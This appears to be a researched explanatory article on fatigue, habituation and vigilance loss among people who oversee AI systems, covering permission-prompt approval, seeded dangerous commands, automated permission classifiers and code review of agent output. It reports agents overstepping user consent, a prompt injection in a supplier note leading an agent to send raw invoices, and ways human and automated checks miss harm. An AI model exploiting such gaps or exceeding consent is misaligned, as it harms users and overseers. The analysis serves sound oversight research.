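# Fatigue and emotional strain in people who oversee AI systems

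## How judgment changes during long monitoring work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person monitor, approve, test or question an AI system, with the power to stop or correct it. Overseers hold very different jobs. Some approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that edit files, run commands or send messages, and that pause for permission before a risky step. Others, such as the safety drivers of self-driving test cars, monitor automated systems for a failure that may not come for weeks. Content reviewers look at what people post and what models produce, much of it violent or sexual, and decide what to remove. Red-teamers act as attackers or abusers to find a model's faults. Some people talk with a capable model for hours at a time, or over months, and have to judge as they go whether its answers are true or good for them.

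Companies and regulators count on all of these people to notice when something is wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied, mostly in other occupations, whether people still notice problems after hours or months of monitoring.

### Five causes of decline

"Fatigue" is a loose word for at least five different things, and they run on different clocks.

People watching for rare events detect fewer of them the longer they watch, even if they started out rested and willing. Psychologists call this effect of time on task the vigilance decrement. It begins within minutes or tens of minutes, and a short break reverses much of it.

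Lost sleep and night work impair people before a monitoring shift begins, and a coffee break does not make up for the lost sleep. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes the usual test. A timer appears on a screen at irregular intervals, the person presses a key to stop it, and the experimenter counts the lapses, usually responses slower than half a second. People who have lost part or all of a night's sleep do markedly worse, even when the test lasts only three minutes.

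Habituation is a weakening response to a message or image that someone has seen many times. It depends more on the prompt than on how tired the person is, so it can affect an approver who slept well and started work ten minutes ago. Rest may do little for it if the same dialogue box appears afterwards.

Emotional exhaustion builds over weeks or months. One source is emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings as a job requires, such as staying calm with an abusive caller. Another is secondary traumatic stress, which means trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering or to records of it.

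Sustained social pressure can shift people's judgment even when they are fully alert. A person or chatbot keeps pushing them in one direction with argument, flattery or appeals to sympathy, and they give ground. A second opinion could help them more than rest.

In working life these causes combine, and a content reviewer on nights may face four of them at once. But evidence about one cause is not evidence about the others, and evidence that the work harms overseers does not establish that it harms their judgment. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, discusses a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group of 1,488 workers who use AI. Those whose work involved a high degree of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue, and some described a "fog" or a "buzzing" that made them step away from the computer. These results describe how people feel.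 Testing whether they also let more errors through requires giving them material with known errors and counting how many they miss, which is how the laboratory study of vigilance began.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies on the work of tank crews, reports that the airmen missed more blips as a watch went on, although they were trained and highly motivated. Noyes notes in a history of the field that radar operators at the time worked eight-hour shifts because hardly anyone knew how long a person could attend to such a screen. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out.

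Mackworth's "clock test", published in 1948, was a simplified monitoring task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one equal step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, so at most about one step in a hundred was a signal. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours without a break, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

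The National Academies chapter reports that participants did well for the first half-hour, but their accuracy then dropped by about 10 per cent and kept declining more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour performed as well as before when they resumed. An hour of monitoring therefore gave better results when a break divided it into two half-hours.

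Two further conditions help narrow down the cause. In one, having to wait for a telephone message lowered participants' performance overall, but detection rose sharply after the message came. It came once, after an hour, and encouraged them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, and participants had instructions to be on high alert while it was there. This made no difference. Klein and Feltmate attribute the call's benefit to the interruption rather than the encouragement, and they add that telling people how well they were doing also reduced the decline. Reminding overseers that their work matters is the cheapest remedy for an employer, but these results suggest it may not help.

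A 1974 review cited in the National Academies chapter found that the decline in detections is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Detection rates vary a good deal between tasks. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three curves from different laboratories, in which detections fell from near 85 per cent to about 75 in one and from around 70 to a little over 50 in the others.

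### Two ways to miss a problem

When a person's hit rate (the share of real problems they flag) falls, they may have become worse at telling problems from harmless items, or more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two explanations by using false alarms as well as hits.

The theory treats each item as producing some impression of how suspicious it looks. Harmless items produce impressions that scatter in a bell curve around a low average; real problems scatter around a higher one; and the curves overlap. The overseer flags everything above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm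 rate (the share of harmless items that the person wrongly flags), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A c of zero means a cut-off halfway between the averages. A positive c means that the person wants more evidence before flagging, and so flags less of both kinds.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, 20 of which are real problems. The table compares the reviewer when fresh with two possible states later in the watch.

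| State | H | F | d′ | c | Problems caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 18 | 98 |
| Later, more reluctant | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 16 | 49 |
| Later, less sensitive | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.96 | 0.30 | 15 | 98 |

A manager who counted only the catches would see 16 in one case and 15 in the other and think them much the same. But the more reluctant reviewer has lost almost nothing in d′ and has mainly moved the cut-off, which halved the false alarms. The less sensitive reviewer has lost nearly a quarter of d′ and has nothing to show for it. (The rise in c in that last row is partly an effect of the arithmetic. The cut-off has not moved relative to the harmless items, as the unchanged F shows, but the midpoint from which c counts has come down.)

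If the manager tries to get back to 90 per cent of problems caught, the reluctant reviewer can do it by lowering the cut-off, with about 112 false alarms, close to the figure for a fresh reviewer. The less sensitive reviewer would raise 245 false alarms at the same hit rate, so pressure to flag more would make the real problems hard to find among the false ones.

A shift in criterion calls for changing what the overseer expects or how serious a miss is to them, through feedback, clear instructions about which error is worse, or seeded tests, which are known problems placed in the stream to see whether the overseer catches them. There is decent evidence that expectation matters. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect more when signals are more frequent, and that those who trained with frequent signals continue to do better even when signals become rare. A loss of sensitivity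 calls for rest, a slower stream, or a display that makes problems stand out more.

### Which of the two changes

Researchers have disagreed about why detection declines during a watch since the first studies that applied signal detection theory to it. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become more cautious about reporting a signal as the watch goes on, but that their sensitivity (d′) does not change. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d′ fell when people watched for brief pauses in a clock hand. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed several dozen experiments and reported that greater caution nearly always accounted for at least part of the decline, and often for all of it. Where d′ fell reliably, it fell by about 20 per cent.

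People may become more cautious about flagging problems during a watch because they learn that problems are rarer than they expected, and gradually lower their rate of flagging to match the true rate. A. Craig found strong support for this explanation in the results of 30 published studies. If it is correct, the adjustment is statistically sensible but makes the overseer less useful as a safeguard.

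Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that sensitivity fell when items came fast and the person had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, rather than with something else on the display. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in most of them, with a median effect of about half a standard deviation. In many of the tasks, the loss was still greatest when items came fast. A content reviewer who checks images in quick succession against a memorized policy seems to work under conditions close to those Parasuraman identified, although this research did not study content review.

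Researchers then questioned whether the measured loss of sensitivity was real. Most people in vigilance experiments raise almost no false alarms, so when they become more cautious, only their hit rate can fall much. This lowers d′, the calculated measure of sensitivity, even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by having participants watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named objects. The second group also saw occasional names of animals without four legs, which tempted them into enough false alarms to measure. d′ fell when the researchers calculated it from all the responses, but not when they used only the targets and the tempting words, though the shift towards caution remained. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had serious problems of theory and method, and Klein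 and Feltmate agree with them that it leaves out large parts of the older literature.

A third possibility is that the person's attention lapses some of the time. Suppose the fresh reviewer from the table is distracted for 15 per cent of the items and flags none of them. H drops to 0.765 and F to 0.085, which gives a d′ of 2.09 and a c of 0.32. These are nearly the figures of the less sensitive reviewer, even though this reviewer is as sensitive as ever when paying attention. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals to separate the three possibilities, and found lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses. When another group applied their method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

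Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured fall in d′, the index of sensitivity, can be an artefact, but that this doesn't justify rejecting all real losses of sensitivity. That seems right. When AI overseers are tested with seeded errors, their hit rate alone can't show whether they have become less sensitive or more reluctant to flag problems. Testers also need enough false alarms to tell the two apart and choose a remedy.

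### Why it happens, and what breaks should do

There are many theories of the vigilance decrement, and three families of them matter here because they disagree about rest.

The oldest practical view was that watching is dull but easy, and that people drift off because they have too little to do. Grier (2003) contrasts this with the later view that vigilance is hard work. In the later view, continuous watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers, so performance declines. If so, a break should help more the more completely it rests the faculties in use, and switching to another demanding screen should help less than doing nothing.

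Theories of boredom and mind-wandering attribute the problem to monotony. In these theories, repetition makes the task routine, so people do it without much thought and their minds wander. If so, almost any change should help, including a switch to a different task, and so should reminders of the work's purpose. According to a related theory, resource control, people have a limited amount of attention that stays constant, but they steadily lose the control that keeps it on the task and away from other thoughts.

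According to the third family, which includes the opportunity-cost model that Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, the mind keeps comparing the present task with other things it could be doing. The longer those go unattended, the more is lost by ignoring them, and people feel that loss as effort. On this view, what the overseer does during a break matters. Ten minutes spent answering a message that has been on their mind should help more than ten minutes spent staring at a wall, and higher stakes or better pay should hold attention for longer.

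Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, interrupted people in the middle of a visual vigilance task and gave some a complete rest and others a different vigilance task with letters and numbers. Complete rest helped more. This counts against the simplest version of the boredom theory, under which a change of task should have helped as much as rest. It does not rule out the theory, because a second vigilance task is unlikely to relieve boredom.

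Evidence on very short breaks counts against resource theory, which holds that attention draws on a limited supply. In a 1958 experiment, H. M. Jenkins interrupted a watch for 30 seconds every five minutes and found that detection declined much less. A supply that runs down over half an hour should not refill in 30 seconds, and Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, list quick recovery among the observations that resource theory fails to explain. They also argue that the boredom account struggles to explain declines in complex and engaging tasks. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will ever cover the data, and that several of these processes run at once in different proportions. This disagreement matters less for scheduling, because all the theories favour some kind of break. They differ mainly on whether moving an overseer to another queue counts as one.

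### From the laboratory to real work

Researchers have long disputed whether these findings apply to real jobs. The clock test has one kind of signal, no context and volunteers with nothing at stake. Its signals are also far more frequent than most disasters. The curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, while someone monitoring a reliable automated system may see none in a month. Researchers made the problem worse by designing tasks that provoke false alarms so that they could measure d′ cleanly. Harry Jerison objected in the 1970s that people on watch typically raise few or no false alarms, and that a task that forces them to may no longer test vigilance.

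Some laboratory results suggest that the decline is not universal. In the 1960s Adams and colleagues had people spend several hours monitoring complicated displays with 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal. The decline was small or absent, though people missed many signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider found no decline once several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic. Experienced operators may also compensate, because they know when trouble is likely and where to look for it.

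Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that such factors moderate the decline but argue that they do not remove it. They rely on a recent review of occupational studies in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguard work, which found that performance worsened within 5 to 15 minutes. Lifeguards' performance declined after five minutes of continuous watching, and experience reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. They also report that time on task explains most of the variance in performance, with effect sizes often above 0.70. However, this statistic (partial eta squared) leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other factors, so it does not mean that long watches cause 70 per cent of the misses in a control room. Many occupational studies are also simulations with professionals, where signals are again more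 frequent than at work. Field tests of short watches, with rare threats and real staff, are better evidence, and airports and breast-screening programmes have provided some.

Sharpe and colleagues make a stronger case about the design of the job. A person who used to search for problems now waits for an algorithm to get one wrong. This shift from active detection to passive monitoring leaves them with the arrangement that suits human attention least. As the system improves, the overseer has fewer reasons to look. Researchers call reduced checking of a system that has been reliable so far automation complacency, and it can set in without any tiredness. Sharpe and colleagues also note that there are no agreed standards, based on this research, for how long a person should monitor continuously.

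### What European law requires

The European Union has nonetheless written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim, as Hallsworth quotes it, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 14 usually does not cover a programmer who approves a coding agent's edits, because ordinary software work is not on the high-risk list.

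The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates that regulation to 24 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

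Hallsworth complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation for the work, or for how long. The complaint is overstated on skill, since Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it is right about duration. The Act sets no maximum length for a monitoring shift and no minimum break, and it does not require anyone to measure whether overseers still catch in their fourth hour what they caught in their first. Technical standards could fill the gap, but they are late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

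## People who approve the actions and code of AI agents

Programmers who use coding agents oversee them at two points. While the agent works, they approve or refuse the steps that need permission. Afterward, they read the code and decide whether to accept it. Both decisions leave a record, so researchers can count what people approved or accepted instead of asking how attentive they felt.

### Permission prompts

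Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to the company's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

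Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a fully alert reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so a 97 per cent approval rate is less worrying than it sounds. Anthropic contrasts this figure with the plans Claude Code proposes, which users reject 39 per cent of the time, so users don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, whereas they have little reason to refuse a request to run the usual tests. Neither figure measures how users would respond to a harmful command.

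*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, against 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more.

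*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In Anthropic's usage data from earlier in 2026, new users let about 20 per cent of sessions run with every action approved automatically, as The Decoder reports, and experienced users did so more often. But according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. Some of them may have stopped checking each step because they prefer to monitor the work as a whole and intervene when needed, rather than out of fatigue.

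### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August post describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

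The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier (here a second AI model) judges risky actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't sway its decision. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the comparison.

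| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the middle column shows, the testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, about 5 per cent. Adding a human to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

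Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

Fatigue did not cause most of the misses. Testers who met the dangerous command early, when they had little reason to be tired, still approved it about 83 per cent of the time. If everyone had done as well as they did, the group would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. So even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 per cent. The share would be larger in a working day with hundreds of prompts.

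Habituation might explain the early failures, since a tester who has clicked through such prompts for months may arrive already habituated. The testers may also have failed because nothing had led them to expect a dangerous command, and some may not have understood what the command would do.

Even the decline from 17 to 5 per cent is hard to interpret, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two rates therefore describe different people. Someone who gets through 50 prompts in a session may click faster than someone who gets through 15, and may have approved the command whenever it appeared. A better experiment would give everyone the same number of prompts at a similar pace and place the dangerous one at random. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the late group or how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that second figure, the false-alarm rate,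 researchers cannot use signal detection theory to tell whether testers were reluctant to refuse or failed to recognise danger.

The testers also had no stake in the code. People guarding their own files might check more carefully, although a deadline could cancel that out. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, and its test used the sort of command that its classifier is designed to block. An earlier version of the full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026),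 by researchers outside Anthropic, reports a similar weakness in a benchmark of automated permission systems, which missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but he points to the 11 per cent that auto mode missed and wants more outside confirmation of its defences. Both points are fair. The testers had nothing at stake, but that does not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6 and 89 per cent. There is strong evidence that people are poor at approving single commands, but only suggestive evidence that they tire over 50 prompts.

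### What the prompt leaves out

An approver can also fail because the approval prompt leaves out relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the prompt does not show what the file contains.

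Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
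| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to bring out the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so tiredness is unlikely to explain why people with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The fuller prompts made people more willing to refuse requests and better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the pooled rates, rises from about 1.3 in the top row to 1.8 in the bottom row. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts better may also help, but the estimated difference between the last two versions is compatible with no effect.

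However, volunteers took about twice as long over each decision with the best prompt as with the short one, and rated the work as much more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, which few programmers would tolerate.

Outside the laboratory, the number of prompts and their lack of detail seem to reinforce each other. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

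A browser game suggests that expecting threats may also help people catch them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 409,000 decisions by players who approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. They knew to look for threats, about a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66 per cent of them. The players were self-selected and the commands were different, so this is not a controlled comparison with Anthropic's 13.6 per cent, but it fits the laboratory finding that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. Of all players, 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

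### Showing people fewer prompts

An obvious remedy is to let software handle the routine requests and send only the risky ones to a person.

Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts in a session, and one dangerous command is equally likely to appear at any point. Take Anthropic's two rates at face value and apply 17 per cent to the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent to the other 150. The average chance of catching the command is

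(50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) ÷ 200 = 0.08

or 8 per cent. Now suppose a filter ranks the requests by risk, shows the programmer the top 20 and lets the other 180 run. With so few prompts the programmer stays at the early rate of 17 per cent, but can only catch what the filter passes on. If the filter passes on a share *p* of dangerous commands, the overall catch rate is 0.17 × *p*. This beats 8 per cent when

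*p* > 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The filter therefore has to pass on at least 47 per cent of the dangerous commands to the reviewer. Picking 20 prompts at random would pass on 10 per cent, so the filter must be much better than chance, though it need not be very good. Even a perfect filter can't raise the catch rate above 17 per cent, because a fresh reviewer catches only that share of the dangerous commands.

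The overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on whether a flag blocks the action or only prompts the user to decide. A filter as good as auto mode was in the experiment (*p* = 0.89) would give a rate of about 15 per cent if a person with these habits made the final decision, and 89 per cent if the flag itself blocked the command. Automatic blocking can also stop harmless actions, but the full system blocked only 0.4 per cent of these in Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents.

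The ceiling of 17 per cent holds only if the programmer reads the 20 risky prompts no better than ordinary ones, which is probably too pessimistic. Someone who knows that each request was selected because it looked risky has reason to expect trouble. They also have time for the fuller kind of prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, since 20 of those would take about 11 minutes. Filtering by itself relieves fatigue, which was the smaller part of the problem. It may help more by giving the programmer time for a proper review.

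Some staff at AI companies do the related job of reading conversations or agent sessions that automated monitors have flagged. None of the studies described here measured how well these reviewers detect problems or whether they get worse at it during a shift. Anthropic analysed flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, but it used a model to grade them. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so differences in the work they gave the agent could explain some of the gap.

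### Reviewers who see the same agents for months

Reviewing code is slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt. The reviewer sees the whole change, can ask for corrections, and often takes hours to respond. Any decline in scrutiny would happen over months.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied reviews in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from AI agents, and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total over seven months of 2025. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had with agents. From the least experienced group to the most experienced, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on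 specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Comparing the early and late halves of people's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Among individuals, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less approving and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, after testing several alternatives. The pull requests did not get smaller. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June while the rate for agents' code rose, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

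Improvements in the agents' code could also explain these changes. Every major agent in the data received updates during 2025. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, so a drop in comments doesn't establish that reviewers paid less attention. Yu and colleagues argue that experience predicts approval better than the calendar date does, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a request waits for someone to open it, so it doesn't show whether reviewers became less attentive either.

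Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the code. The rate of faults found later in approved changes should have risen if reviewers had become careless, and stayed level or fallen if their trust was justified. Researchers could test this more directly by planting known faults in the review queue.

Other data suggest that reviewers do not simply approve whatever agents produce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. An average that covers only reviewed code can therefore overstate how thoroughly people check AI-generated code overall.

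In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether fading attention shows in the reviewers' language. They took 10,104 comments from the same set of reviews and measured variety of vocabulary, information content, how often the comments referred to specific code, and how often they proposed an action or asked a question. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but none of the four measures declined with experience, and average comment length stayed at about 17.5 words.

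Yu and colleagues did find a change when they used sentence embeddings, numerical representations that place comments with similar meanings close together. A reviewer's later comments were further from their earlier ones than chance would predict. However, each reviewer drifted in a different direction, and moving to a new project or topic could produce the same result. A classifier trained to recognise comments from the later half of a reviewer's history scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), against 0.71 for always answering "late", which is too small an improvement to build a warning system on. The follow-up used the same reviews, so it does not independently confirm the rise in approvals.

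### Defects that pass the tests

The GitHub data contain no known faults, so they can't show how many faults reviewers miss. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code and had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

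Participants readily identified the visible defects, but they found and fixed the silent ones in only 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). They were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor would have learned little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

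In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but often the extra checking could not have exposed the fault. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

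Participants improved during the session, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. In the second round they recognised more of the defects and their checks seemed better targeted, though they didn't check more often. Two rounds of short tasks are a weak test of fatigue, but learning clearly outweighed it over this period.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It would fit automation complacency. If one good result is enough to restore trust, people overseeing a mostly reliable agent would be less careful nearly all the time.

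Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success.

### The survey on "brain fry"

None of these experiments measured how the work affects people who do it over months. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues), in the *Harvard Business Review*, addresses that question with the Boston Consulting Group survey that linked AI oversight to mental fatigue. Workers whose jobs involved more oversight also reported 14 per cent more mental effort and 19 per cent more information overload, according to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026).

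The survey asked AI users whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", as quoted in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Fourteen per cent said yes. According to HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*, this group reported 33 per cent more decision fatigue than other users, 11 per cent more frequent minor errors and 39 per cent more frequent major errors. Thirty-four per cent of them actively intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

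The figures on fatigue and on leaving are good reasons for employers to pay attention. The figures on errors are weak evidence about judgement, because respondents recalled their own errors, and someone who feels overwhelmed may remember more mistakes or judge them more harshly. The silent-defect experiment suggests that people may also underreport errors, since they can't report the ones they never noticed. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their own fatigue, which is difficult. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether the fatigue led to mistakes, the mistakes led to fatigue, or a bad workload caused both.

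"Decision fatigue" also needs careful use, because psychologists use the term for a proposed drift towards easier or safer choices after many decisions in a row. Testing for it requires a record of the choices, and workers who say they have too many decisions to make are only describing how the job feels. The survey also covered all kinds of AI use. "Brain fry" was most common in marketing, at 26 per cent according to ITPro, so much of the reported strain may have come from working with AI tools rather than from guarding against their errors.

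Wu and colleagues found similarly mixed results among programmers. Of their 203 respondents, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. Agents had taken over much of the writing but left them with the tiring work of understanding code they had not written.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

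In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these points into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than a person can follow, and the person is usually trying to get their own work done at the same time. So they take shortcuts, such as accepting a plan because it reads well or code because it passes the tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they would need to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more.

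Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train new models on them, tired people's approvals will reward plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident. Such plans and summaries make careless approval more likely.

Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Shortcuts are well documented, including in the silent-defect experiment. The link between programming skill and detection partly supports the idea that overseers who lost their skills would catch less. But Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the loss of skill comes largely from research on people who use AI or other automation, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. This does not establish that approving an agent's actions for a year makes someone a worse approver.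 Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

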